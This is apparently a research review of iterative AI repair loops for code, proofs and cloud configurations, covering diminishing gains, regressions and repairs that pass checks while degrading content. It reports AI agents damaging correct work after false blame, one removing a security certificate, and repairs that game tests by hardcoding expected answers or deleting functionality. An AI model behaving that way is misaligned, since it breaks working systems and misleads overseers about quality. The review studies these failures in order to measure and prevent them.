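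Suppose a text is faultless but the critic makes k false complaints about it in every round. A loop that stops only after a round with no complaints will never end. If a filter rejects each false complaint with probability r, independently of the others, it rejects all k in a round with probability rᵏ, so the loop takes 1 ÷ rᵏ rounds on average. With five complaints per round, that is about 1.7 rounds if the filter rejects 90 per cent of them, 6 if it rejects 70 per cent, and 32 if it rejects half. These figures are optimistic because they assume that acting on a false complaint does no harm.

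In *Spark-to-Paper*, Qian, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a filter of this kind into a system that writes research papers. Several reviewers work separately and must quote the passage behind each complaint. The system then tries to refute each complaint by checking whether the problem is absent, dealt with elsewhere in the paper, or outside the paper's stated scope. Only complaints that survive go to the reviser, and the review ends when a round produces no new surviving complaints.

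Blinded raters judged 57 of the complaints and confirmed 42, or 74 per cent. This is much higher than the precision in Song's experiment, but Song counted only complaints about planted errors as correct. In a separate test with 36 planted unsupported claims, the system caught 25 with its basic checks, 29 after adding self-review and 33 after adding the adversarial review. That test added the whole review stage at once, so it doesn't show how much quoting and refuting contributed. Filtering complaints can also discard real faults.

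Further complaints can also be correct. Song used new sessions to review the paper on Cross-Context Review itself. The first session found 15 errors. After Song corrected them, another session focused on the references and found ten more, including seven entries with invented or incorrect author names. The first published version still cited Tsui's paper on self-correction for figures that do not appear in that paper.

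Qian and colleagues also describe a loop that filtering cannot fix. Their system runs an experiment, concludes that the results do not support its hypothesis, revises the method, and then reaches the same conclusion again. The critic may be right every time, because the idea may not work. Qian and colleagues therefore limit the system to seven of these cycles, after which it records the attempt in a failure report and starts again with a different idea.

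## How quickly do the gains from repeated program repair run out?

Loops that repair programs usually stop when the program passes, because a compiler or test suite can report that nothing is wrong, whereas a critic told to find faults in a text can keep finding them indefinitely. Researchers plot the share of programs that have passed after each round. On small programming tasks, this share tends to rise steeply in the first round or two and barely move after the fourth. A pass means only that the program satisfied the tests, a limitation discussed in a later section.

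### Gains per round

Kiecker and colleagues ran five repair workflows, one of them in two variants, for up to ten rounds with three inexpensive models: Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the relative rise in the share of completed tasks from each round to the next, averaged over the models. For example, going from 40 to 50 per cent of tasks is a rise of 25 per cent. The last column compounds these averages, so it is approximate.

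| Workflow (rises in per cent) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Share of ten-round gain reached by round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat, writing tests | 266.7 | 92.2 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 5.9 | 0.0 | 77 |
| INTERVENOR, writing code | 6.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 67 |
| CASCADE, writing tests | 14.3 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, writing code | 4.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 91 |
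| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests withheld at first | 871.4 | 11.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 97 |
| LDB, translating code | 31.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 96 |

The rise of 871 per cent overstates how well the model repairs programs. In the ordinary variant of OpenCodeInterpreter, the first prompt includes the tests. In the other variant, the model learns what the tests require only when its program fails them, so the first round of "repair" largely gives it instructions that the first prompt left out. After that round, the two variants behave much alike. A large gain in round 1 can therefore be due as much to a poor first prompt as to skill at repair.

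Kiecker and colleagues conclude that the shape of the curve depends more on the workflow than on the model. On the translation task, Qwen started near 30 per cent and Gemma near 85, yet both curves flattened at about the same round. But each workflow had its own dataset, so the tasks may explain some of the differences between workflows. Only the two OpenCodeInterpreter variants used the same tasks. Stronger models may need fewer rounds, and the small late gains could be noise because the researchers did not repeat every run.

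*SAFEdit* (Tarshish, Ezra Gafniel and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison. It tested GPT-4.1 on the same 445 code edits in two workflows, each limited to three rounds. A single agent completed 60.0 per cent of the edits. A workflow that split the job between a planner, an editor and a verifier completed 68.6 per cent, up from 51.2 per cent before any repair.

Other evidence suggests that the model matters more. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, Zhang and Kothari (2026) used the same loop to give four models up to ten attempts at each of 32 hard LeetCode problems. The two models without reasoning training often levelled off after one or two rounds, while the two reasoning models kept solving more. DeepSeek-R1 solved none of the 32 in an earlier single-attempt test, but solved 22 in a trial run of the loop. Some of that gain is regression to the mean,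 because the researchers chose problems that models had already failed.

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on 500 real software bugs. Agents built on the same model agreed far more often about which bugs they could fix than agents built on the same framework, and the gap between frameworks shrank as models improved. These are final results rather than results after each round, so they don't directly contradict Kiecker and colleagues. The model may mostly determine which tasks an agent can solve, while the workflow may mostly determine how many rounds it needs.

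Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, tested seven models from Meta, Alibaba and Google on HumanEval and MBPP, with up to four rounds of repair. Each repair prompt contained the problem, the last program and the error message. Repair added 5 to 17 points on HumanEval and 16 to 30 on MBPP, and the first two rounds supplied 76 to 95 per cent of the gain. Adding up the HumanEval results of all seven models gives:

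| Round | Programs still failing | Repaired in this round | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 229 | 78 | 34.1% |
| 2 | 151 | 21 | 13.9% |
| 3 | 130 | 16 | 12.3% |
| 4 | 114 | 4 | 3.5% |

The other 110 never passed. Some of the early repairs may have fixed formatting. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most on HumanEval, but its first score was low partly because the program that extracted the code mishandled the model's reasoning text.

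The repair prompt mattered too. When Arimbur asked Llama 3.3 70B to work out the cause of the error step by step, its pass rate rose from 84.1 to 96.3 per cent in two rounds. With only the error message, it rose from 81.1 to 87.8 per cent. The starting scores differed by three points even though the first prompt was the same and the temperature was 0, so results from any study that runs each configuration once need caution.

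### Why the curves never fall

These scores are cumulative and cannot fall, because a program leaves the loop when it passes. A flat line after round four means that the loop is repairing few of the remaining programs. It does not show what more rounds would do to the programs that have already passed.

Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, let repair continue even when a program was already correct. They had two small models look for bugs and fix them for up to 100 rounds in 800 C++ programs from programming contests, some correct and some not. The models saw only the current code, with no test results. In one setting, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite started from correct programs and fixed one supposed bug at a time. Each round broke 29.3 per cent of the programs that were then correct and repaired 6.2 per cent of the incorrect ones. When the model rewrote the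 whole file instead, the rates were 16.5 and 4.0 per cent. Some runs alternated indefinitely between a correct and an incorrect version. A cumulative chart would have counted every program that started correct as solved from round 0, even if a later round broke it.

An unreliable checker can send correct work back for revision even when the loop allows correct work to exit. *FormalRx* (2026) describes a system that translates mathematical statements into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A verifier model decides which translations need revision. Over three rounds, revision corrected 4, 6 and 3 translations, but each round also broke 2 correct ones that the verifier had wrongly rejected.

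### Easy repairs come first

A flattening curve need not mean that the repairer is getting worse. As with Wu and colleagues' falling repair rates, the easy cases may simply leave first. Suppose 1,000 programs fail, and half of them have a 60 per cent chance of repair in each round while the other half have a 5 per cent chance:

| Round | Easy programs left | Hard programs left | Share of remaining programs repaired |
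|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 32.5% |
| 2 | 200 | 475 | 21.3% |
| 3 | 80 | 451 | 13.3% |
| 4 | 32 | 429 | 8.8% |
| 5 | 13 | 407 | 6.7% |

After ten rounds, about 70 per cent of the programs pass. If every program had the average 32.5 per cent chance of passing in each round, 98 per cent would pass by then. Extrapolating from the first round therefore greatly overestimates the gains from later rounds.

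Some kinds of error are much easier to repair than others. In Arimbur's HumanEval runs, models repaired about 77 per cent of undefined-name errors but only 45 per cent of errors where the program ran but gave a wrong answer. Zhang and Kothari counted an error as fixed if the next version passed more tests. By that measure, the models fixed 15 of 17 compile errors, about 35 per cent of wrong answers and about 20 per cent of programs that were too slow.

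In one hard case, DeepSeek-R1's first solution to a problem about paths through a tree passed 99.56 per cent of the tests before exceeding the time limit. The next nine versions also timed out, and all but one passed the same share of tests. The problem needed a faster algorithm, but the feedback contained only instructions to optimise the existing one.

*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* (ICML 2026) gives the strongest evidence that a repair's success depends more on the problem than on the round. The study followed GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 through ten repair attempts on four sets of programming problems. The models wrote several first drafts for each problem. A failed draft was 36 times as likely to be repaired if another draft for the same problem had passed without repair. Repair therefore worked mostly on problems that the model could already solve some of the time, so writing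 a new draft might work as well.

The first attempt at repair produced 53 per cent of the total gain in tests passed. After that attempt, the pass rate for programs that would eventually recover was 46 percentage points higher than for the others. For about 38 per cent of the programs that never recovered, the repairer returned the same wrong program for ten attempts. These programs had reached a fixed point at the outset, with violations remaining. This is more consistent with some programs being hard to repair from the start than with the repairer becoming less effective over time.

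Repair rates probably don't fall only because the easy programs are fixed first. When the prompt contained the full history of earlier attempts, the share of unrecovered programs that kept repeating rose to about 49 per cent. Including the history did not improve recovery overall, and it lowered recovery on the competition problems by 7.5 points. A long record of failures may lead a model to copy them. Adnan and Kuhn's Debugging Decay Index summarises the fall in repair rates but does not separate this effect from the loss of easy cases.

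### Long-running coding agents

A coding agent chooses when to read a file, edit it or run a test, and each action usually counts as a turn. A hundred turns may include only a few rounds of repair, so a cap of three rounds is very different from a cap of three turns. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, the agent in *SWE-Master* (2026) most often used 120 to 140 turns on a software bug.

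In most types of task in *EngiWorld* (2026), a test of agents on professional engineering software, failed runs took 1.7 to 4.0 times as many turns as successful ones. This may again be because hard tasks both take longer and fail more often. To control for difficulty, Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same bug and found that failed runs were shorter. This does not prove that extra turns help, because the agents that work longer may be better agents.

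More turns don't seem to make up for a weak model. *SWE-CI* (2026) gave 20 models up to 20 turns to make a series of changes to existing software. The weaker models tended to use all their turns and leave requirements unmet, while the stronger ones finished early. In *SaaSBench* (2026), where agents build whole business applications, GPT-5.4 scored 7.4 per cent after 36 steps and MiniMax M2.7 scored 6.8 per cent after 279 steps.

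The turn budget can still cut runs short. In EngiWorld's tasks that combine several engineering programs, 57 per cent of runs hit the turn limit. The share ranged from 21 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 79 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen3.8 Max. It is unclear from these figures how many of those runs would have succeeded with more turns.

Later rounds help more when the goal is a better score rather than a pass. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) had agents speed up existing applications. In 19 of the 31 runs whose versions the researchers could compare, the last correct version was more than 5 per cent faster than the first correct one. In the other 12, the last correct version gained less than that or was slower.

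*TDAD* (2026) ran a loop in which an agent revised a tool that helps other agents find the tests an edit might affect. The loop kept only revisions that improved results. The first revision cut the tool's instructions from 107 lines to 20, and the share of bugs that a small model could fix with the tool rose from 12 to 50 per cent. Three more revisions raised this to 60 per cent. The paper says the loop had converged by round 5, but two of the four accepted revisions came in rounds 12 and 13, after six rejections in a row.

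### Formal proofs

Proof checkers such as Lean are about as reliable as a checker can be, so a loop can run for a long time without accepting a faulty proof of the stated theorem. The gains from repeated repair depend heavily on how much the repairer can change.

In *Fix, Not Just Resample*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) tested the repair of single proof steps. Their system proposes several possible next steps, and when Lean rejects one, a small model tries to fix it using the error message. With eight proposals at each point and no repair, the system proved 34.8 per cent of 1,990 theorems. Allowing one repair per rejected step added a net 77 theorems, a second added 2 and a third added 1, while the average time per theorem rose from 201 seconds to 486. In the run with one repair, only 6.2 per cent of 89,634 rejected steps became usable. The rate was 14.6 per cent for steps that had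 made no progress and 1.8 per cent for type mismatches, which usually require a different proof strategy rather than an edit to the step.

Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, let Claude Opus 4.5 revise whole proofs of 100 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. Repeated revision improved results more than any other part of their system. When the model was given only its previous attempt, the gains tailed off, partly because it repeated old mistakes. Giving it five attempts helped. Having it keep short notes on what it had learned worked better still, with 7 per cent more theorems proved at 20 per cent lower cost.

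This seems to conflict with *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, where the history did not help. The content of the history may explain part of the difference, since notes can record a lesson without including failed text that a model might copy. The tasks also differ. A Lean proof can be partly finished, with placeholders marking the gaps, so a record of earlier attempts contains usable work as well as errors.

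*LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest productive loops. Its system turns entire research papers into Lean proofs. It first writes a plan of small lemmas with the proofs left blank. In each round, separate agents try to prove the lemmas whose prerequisites are ready, and a repair agent then corrects parts of the plan that turned out to be wrong. Three runs took 17, 19 and 40 rounds, cost between $189 and $624 in model use, and proved all seven target theorems along with 251 supporting results.

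In the 40-round run, the repair agent reopened one lemma in ten different rounds before the proof succeeded. With a cap of three or four attempts, the agent would have abandoned it. Most lemmas did not need such repeated repair. In the 19-round run, all 16 reported problems concerned just two parts of the argument, and no other lemma was blocked.

Repeated repair did not always produce a proof. An earlier version of the system worked on the same paper for about twelve days, restarted its plan about eight times and proved none of the four target theorems. Its repair agent could not see the original paper, so it invented mathematics to fill the gaps and moved further from the argument it was meant to follow. The current version also failed on a different paper, a disproof of a conjecture about distances between points. Lean's library lacked most of the number theory the disproof needed, and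 the run stalled on the same lemma round after round.

### How far small benchmarks carry over

HumanEval and MBPP problems each ask for one short function, and current models solve most of them, which is enough to make the curves flatten early. Gemini 2.5 Flash initially failed 22 of the 164 HumanEval problems and repaired 15 of them in round 1, leaving only 7 for all later rounds. On 50 harder competition problems, Arimbur found that repair raised the same model's share of problems solved from 0 to 16 per cent, while two of the other three models solved only one more problem each. Part of Flash's gain may have come from learning the required input format.

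Single functions also lack the sequential steps of a long job. Suppose a theorem depends on ten lemmas that the loop must prove in order, and each round is one attempt at a lemma with a 50 per cent chance of success. For a single lemma, the gains are as front-loaded as in any of the studies above, with a 97 per cent chance of a proof within five rounds. The whole theorem takes at least ten rounds, and the chance of finishing it is 15 per cent by round 15, 59 per cent by round 20 and 89 per cent by round 25. A researcher who stopped after five rounds would see no finished theorems and might conclude that the loop did not work.

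The finding that most gains come early therefore applies better to the parts of a job than to the whole job. A three-round cap based on HumanEval would be a mistake for a system like LeanMarathon, and LeanMarathon's 40 rounds don't justify retrying a single function 40 times.

The calculation also assumes that a lemma stays proved. In LeanMarathon's longest run, repairs to the plan forced the system to discard and redo 12 complete proofs. Ordinary software offers less protection, because a change can alter the behaviour of finished code without causing a compiler error. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), agents repeatedly extended their own programs to meet new requirements. The cost of each stage rose with no matching improvement in correctness, and no agent completed every stage of any problem.

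## How often does a repair break something that worked?

Bug fixes written by people also break working code. Braz and colleagues studied 78 security flaws at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and found that earlier bug fixes had introduced them. According to Agyekum and Santos's summary of the study, the developers focused on the bug in front of them, worked under pressure to deliver, and did not discuss security while making the fix. Because the sample includes only bad fixes, we can't tell from it what share of all fixes are bad. That share is easier to measure in repair loops, where a checker runs after every change, but it depends heavily on what counts as breaking something.

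### Regressions in cloud configurations

Agyekum and Santos gave Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large 458 tasks, each asking for a cloud configuration in Terraform, a language for describing servers, storage and access rights. Each model then received Checkov's findings on its configurations for up to five rounds. Varying the prompt and temperature produced 5,968 timelines, each the series of versions that one task went through under one set-up.

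The analysis followed 30 security checks, some of which apply to several parts of a configuration. In the earlier example, one encryption rule covers two storage buckets and a repair leaves one of them unencrypted, so the check passes for one bucket and fails for the other. This is a regression under standard counting because the check passed before the repair and now fails somewhere. It is not a regression under strict counting, which includes only checks that passed everywhere before the repair and fail everywhere after it.

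| | Standard | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines with a regression, of 5,968 | 823 (13.8%) | 194 (3.3%) |
| Rounds with a regression, of 4,440 | 1,103 (24.8%) | 231 (5.2%) |
| Regressions in total | 2,639 | 282 |

Agyekum and Santos conclude that most apparent regressions are measurement artefacts, and they treat 3.3 per cent as the defensible figure. That is too generous to the repairs, because strict counting misses real regressions such as the bucket in the example that lost its encryption. Standard counting can also record a regression where there is none. If one bucket is encrypted, the other is not, and a repair changes neither, standard counting still treats the check as passing before the repair and failing after it. Results for each bucket would show how many of the 629 disputed timelines are real regressions, but the analysis used only results for whole checks.

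The choice of count also affects whether one model looks worse than the other. When the prompt included relevant documentation, 351 of Mistral's 929 timelines had a standard regression, against 44 of Gemini's 1,297. Neither model had any strict regressions. The totals average 0.59 new failures per round by the standard count and 0.06 by the strict count, a range too wide to estimate m in the branching model.

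### More oscillations than regressions

The study's oscillation rate is inconsistent with its regression rate. At least one check changed result and then changed back in 1,698 timelines (28.5 per cent), about twice as many as had a regression. But any check that does this must go from pass to fail at some point, so at least 875 timelines contain a pass-to-fail change that the study did not count as a regression. For one check on access policies, 925 timelines oscillated but the study counted only 298 regressions.

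Missing results are the most likely reason. Counting a regression requires Checkov results from two consecutive rounds, but the definition of oscillation doesn't. A check that passes in round 1, has no result in round 2, fails in round 3 and passes in round 4 has oscillated, but its failure isn't counted as a regression. Such gaps are common. Only 4,440 of the 10,177 sets of results in rounds 1 to 5 have a usable result from the round before. The regression count also excludes repeated attempts at the same round, which the oscillation count may have included.

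If gaps are the reason, Agyekum and Santos are wrong to treat 13.8 per cent as an upper bound. The rate is also low because it includes timelines that could not show a regression. There were only 4,440 comparable rounds, so at least 1,528 timelines had none. Among timelines with at least one comparable round, the standard rate is at least 18.5 per cent. The rate could also be too high, because some timelines may combine rounds from separate runs of the same task, which would create flips that no repair caused.

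The scores for each round need similar care:

| Round | Timelines with results | Average share of checks passed | Timelines with a regression so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,649 | 73.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 3,151 | 74.7% | 13.0% |
| 2 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 17.8% |
| 3 | 1,878 | 83.1% | 20.8% |
| 4 | 1,393 | 83.4% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 1,029 | 82.6% | 23.3% |

Once a timeline has had a regression, it stays counted in the last column, so that column can fall between rounds 3 and 4 only because the set of remaining timelines changed. Such a change may also explain the dip in the pass rate in round 5. Suppose three timelines pass 100, 80 and 70 per cent of their checks in round 4, an average of 83.3. The first is finished and leaves the loop. If the other two improve to 84 and 76 per cent, the average drops to 80 although no timeline got worse. The dip is therefore weak evidence that fifth repairs do harm.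 Following the same timelines from one round to the next would be a fairer test.

### What goes wrong in a repair

Agyekum and Santos used a program to classify the change behind each regression. In 79.0 per cent of the rounds with a standard regression, the repair had restructured the configuration, meaning that it added or removed a type of resource, or changed the number of resource blocks by at least two. Small edits that left the text nearly identical accounted for 15.5 per cent, and deleted security settings for 3.6 per cent. Nobody checked these labels by hand. The program also looked for restructuring first, so a repair that both restructured the configuration and deleted an encryption setting counts only as restructuring.

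These shares cover only the rounds that went wrong, so they don't show how often harmless repairs also restructured a file. The amount of code changed is more informative because the study measured it for both groups. Rounds with a regression changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for the others. Large rewrites may well be dangerous, but large configurations also have more lines to change and more checks to fail, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

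The study's best predictor of a regression is the number of checks that appear, disappear or change status in a round. This number is less useful as a warning sign than it looks, because a regression is itself a change of status and so adds to the count.

In 967 of the 2,639 standard regressions (36.6 per cent), the check later passed again, four fifths of the time in the next round. For strict regressions, the share was 44.0 per cent. Regressions in a timeline's last round had no chance to recover, so longer runs might have reversed more of them, although a check that has recovered can fail again.

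### Security under repeated improvement

Agyekum and Santos's 13.8 per cent cannot be meaningfully compared with the 37.6 per cent that an earlier study found for ordinary code. They describe their figure as lower but concede that the measures differ. In the earlier study, *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) give 37.6 per cent as the increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, not as a share of programs. The figure comes from the abstract, and neither the text nor the tables show how they calculated it. They chose starting programs with no known vulnerabilities, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined, so the increase must be measured from some later round.

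The rest of the results are easier to interpret. GPT-4o revised ten C and Java programs for ten rounds under each of four kinds of request, which produced 400 versions. Analysis tools and human reviewers then looked for vulnerabilities:

| Request | Vulnerabilities over ten rounds | Of these, critical |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Make it faster or leaner | 124 | 37 |
| Make it better | 67 | 14 |
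| Make it more secure | 38 | 7 |

The average version had 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds 3 to 7 and 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10. When first asked to make one program faster, the model removed the bounds checks that kept memory access safe. It also did harm when asked to improve security, for example by replacing standard encryption functions with its own. The code became more secure in only 27 per cent of the rounds with security requests, mostly in the first three rounds.

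The model received no findings and the code had no known faults to fix, so this was not a repair loop in the usual sense. The first round could only leave the vulnerability count at zero or raise it. Many of the vulnerabilities that appeared when the request was for features were probably in new code, so they are not regressions. But GPT-4o, now an old model, did remove existing protections when the request was about something else, and sometimes when it was about security.

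### Vague findings and wide edits

If a checker reports only that "access control is weak", the repairer has to guess where the problem is. Cheng (2026), in *Detect-Repair-Verify for Securing LLM-Generated Code*, argues that repairs based on vague reports spread across files and interfaces, and that later rounds then have to undo the side effects. This is plausible, but Cheng's experiment did not test it. For every repair, Cheng told the models to make the smallest change that would work, and the experiment did not compare vague reports with precise ones.

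The experiment used three versions of a course-management website, written in Python, JavaScript and PHP. They passed all 37 of their functional tests and failed all 26 of their security tests. ChatGPT-5 and GLM-5 each tried to fix every security failure, and tried again if the first attempt did not work. First attempts fixed 16 of the 52 failures (26 for each model) and broke no functional tests. Second attempts brought the total to 40, but three functional tests then failed, or about one for every 13 fixes. With only 8 to 15 functional tests per website, other breakages could easily have gone unnoticed. New security faults were even harder to detect, because every security test was failing at the start.

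Cheng measured whether the failed repairs targeted the right place, and 32 of the 36 unsuccessful first attempts did not. Every report included a repair plan, so even a detailed report can be wrong about the location. Some of the improvement on the second attempt probably came from the extra code that the models received with the test results.

### Correct code sent for repair

In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six current models review short Python and Java programs, 424 of them labelled correct and 612 containing a bug. The models rejected 10.6 per cent of the correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 16.0 per cent when also asked to explain the problem and fix it. Of the 406 fixes they proposed for correct programs, 335 still passed the tests, 50 failed them and 21 did not run, so 17.5 per cent of the fixes broke a working program.

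On closer examination, Farrag found that 79 of the programs labelled correct failed on some valid input, so some of the rejections were right. With corrected labels, the models rejected only 5.9 per cent of correct programs, but 35 of the 121 remaining fixes (28.9 per cent) did damage. Farrag searched for hidden defects mainly in programs that a model had rejected, so the corrected rejection rate may be slightly too low.

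Multiplying the two rates shows that a pipeline that applies every proposed fix would break about 2.8 per cent of correct programs according to the original labels, or 1.7 per cent according to the corrected ones. It would also repair about 92 per cent of the buggy programs. By the break-even condition, it would help as long as fewer than about 97 or 98 per cent of the programs were already correct. Out of 1,000 programs, 50 of them buggy, it would repair about 46 and break between 16 and 27. Real bugs in large projects are harder to find and fix than bugs in short functions. Even with short functions, the share of rejected buggy programs that were successfully fixed fell from 93 to 85 per cent on the two most demanding sets of tests.

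The balance can be much worse when the reviewer is weaker than the writer. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 medium and hard programming problems and review each other's drafts as well as their own. The reviewer could not run the code. It had to return a complete program, which could be the original draft:

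| Writer | Reviewer | Failing drafts fixed | Passing drafts broken | Passing before | Passing after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 83 | 104 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 83 | 98 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 106 | 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 106 | 96 |

GPT-5.5 broke more than ten of Claude's working drafts, so fixing all ten failing ones would not have made up for the damage. Its corruption rate was 12 per cent on Claude's drafts and 7 per cent on its own, the latter close to the 8 per cent for Llama 3.2 in Reitich's test without helper material. The counts are small, and not every fix required programming skill. In one case, Claude only removed formatting marks that had prevented the test system from reading the program.

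Farrag cites a 2026 study by Kim in which models that could not run the code introduced failures while refining code that already passed its tests. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* also describes regressions when models refine code, and it uses the same family of programming problems as Xiang and colleagues.

Agents can damage finished work even when they have good reason to leave it alone. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave agents 365 tasks in which some work was already complete and correct, then blamed that work for a problem it had not caused. The agents had records that supported the work, but they could not reach the systems holding the facts that would have disproved the accusation. The right response was to change nothing and ask for evidence.

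Among 14 models running in Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 damaged the work in the smallest share of runs (12.5 per cent) and MiniMax-M2.7 in the largest (60.1 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48.2 per cent. In one task, it removed a website's security certificate even though it had recognised that there was no replacement and that removing the certificate would disable encrypted connections.

Mao and colleagues designed the accusations to be impossible to check, and some came from an authority figure or under time pressure, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary loops. A repairer that can rerun a failing test is better able to check whether a reported fault is real. The closest parallel is a loop in which the checker is another model that reports a fault without a test that reproduces it.

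### Remedies, tried and untried

**Small edits.** Agyekum and Santos suggest telling the repairer to change as little as possible, but did not try it. Cheng applied this rule to every repair, so there are no repairs without it for comparison. After reading a selection of cases, Xiang and colleagues thought that helpful reviewers kept the draft's structure and harmful ones started over, but they did not measure how often either happened.

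The nearest thing to a direct comparison gives the opposite result. In Wang-Lin and colleagues' runs that started from correct programs, the model broke nearly twice as large a share of correct programs per round when it fixed one supposed bug at a time as when it rewrote the whole file. Limiting the size of an edit doesn't help if the edit is unnecessary, and it would do little to prevent the regressions in cloud configurations that came from changes to nearly identical text.

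A repair loop can protect what already passes by locking either the text or the requirement. For the bridge summary, forbidding changes to the sentences that state the five facts would make the text impossible to shorten, but rejecting any version that loses a fact would still allow the 28-word solution. Agyekum and Santos propose a lock on passing checks for cloud configurations but have not built one.

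Mao and colleagues tested something similar with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 in four agent systems. Without protection, the agents damaged the work in 41.9 per cent of runs. A written rule requiring them to first present new evidence that they could check in the workspace reduced this to 13.2 per cent. A gate that blocked destructive actions until the agent cited such evidence, or a user confirmed the request again, reduced it to 11.9 per cent. A version of the gate that applied only when the agent seemed to be accepting blame or ignoring evidence reduced it to 10.8 per cent.

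However, every accusation in these tests was false, and by design, the workspace never contained the evidence needed to settle it. A system that refused all changes would have scored perfectly. Someone would have to run the same test with justified complaints to find out how many necessary repairs the gates would block.

**Flagging regressions in the feedback.** A checker's report usually lists current failures without distinguishing old from new. Agyekum and Santos suggest adding a warning when a check that used to pass now fails, but they don't test this idea either. In the bridge summary, the warning would show that the repairer's last cut had removed the fact about access on foot, so the repairer might shorten something else. A simple experiment would run the same loop with and without the warnings. They would be worth adding only if more regressions were undone than the 36.6 per cent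 that recovered without them.

Farrag tested the related idea of showing a reviewer what the program does correctly, by running the examples given in each programming task and adding the results to the prompt. This lowered the rejection rate for correct programs by 1.5 percentage points with the original labels but had no clear effect with the corrected ones.

Farrag also tested a filter, devised by Jin and Chen, that checks a rejection by running the original program and the proposed fix on the same test inputs. The filter overturns the rejection if the two behave identically on every input, or if the fix fails where the original works. It overturned 62 of 195 rejections of Python programs labelled correct, while the share of buggy programs accepted rose slightly, from 0.8 to 1.2 per cent. The filter worked almost as well with the examples in the task descriptions as with the benchmark's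 hidden tests.

A reviewer that can run code still needs such a filter. Farrag had OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, review 300 programs. It ran commands in 171 of the reviews, but in 168 of these it first replaced the submitted program with its own fix and tested only that. It rejected 26 of the 143 correct programs. Testing the fix cannot show whether the original was broken, so the pipeline should run the original on the reported failure before asking for a repair.

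## Can content pass every check and still get worse?

The regressions in the previous section were detected because a check that used to pass began to fail. A repair can also damage something that no check covers, and then the loop reports success. Suppose a function has to decide whether a year is a leap year, and its tests check only that 1900 and 2023 are not leap years and that 2024 is.

```
def is_leap(year):            # round 0
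    return year % 4 == 0

def is_leap(year):            # round 1
    answers = {1900: False, 2023: False, 2024: True}
    return answers.get(year, False)
```

The first version passes two of the three tests and fails the other because it treats 1900 as a leap year. The repaired version passes all three because it stores their expected answers, but it returns "not a leap year" for every other year. From 1901 to 2100, the first version is wrong only about 2100, while the repaired one is wrong about 48 leap years. The repair therefore lowers the share of correct answers over those 200 years from 99.5 to 76 per cent.

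A loop selects for a low count of the violations its checker can detect. If the easiest way to remove a violation harms something unchecked, the loop tends to cause that harm. Edits can also introduce undetected faults by accident. The loop doesn't select for these, but they can accumulate because the checker never flags them for repair.

The branching model gives a rough estimate of the number of hidden faults. If each repair creates m detectable violations and h hidden faults on average, a draft with V violations needs an average of V ÷ (1 − m) repairs to pass and gains hV ÷ (1 − m) hidden faults. With ten violations and h at 0.1, that is about 1.3 hidden faults when m is 0.2, and 5 when m is 0.8. The calculation assumes that no repair removes a hidden fault by chance. It suggests that content deserves more suspicion if it needed many repairs than if it passed quickly.

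An imperfect checker does not necessarily make content worse. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a score that is always too high by the same amount still ranks every version correctly. Content can get worse when the checker overrates some versions relative to others and the repairer can produce those versions.

### Patches that passed by deleting code

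Some repairs in the early GenProg trials removed functionality. In a later evaluation, GenProg's developers reported fixing 55 of 105 defects in large C programs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the patches and found correct ones for only 2 defects. For 37 of the 55, no patch even produced the right output on the existing tests. Some of the test scripts checked only that the program exited without an error code.

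Of the 110 GenProg patches that passed the tests, 104 amounted to deleting functionality, and some of the patches introduced new security holes. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. Kali found passing patches for 27 defects, compared with 18 for GenProg, but its patches were correct for only 3 defects.

They also reran GenProg on the defects it had patched incorrectly, using corrected scripts and extra tests that exposed the bad patches. GenProg then produced no patches at all, so the better tests blocked the bad repairs but didn't lead to correct ones.

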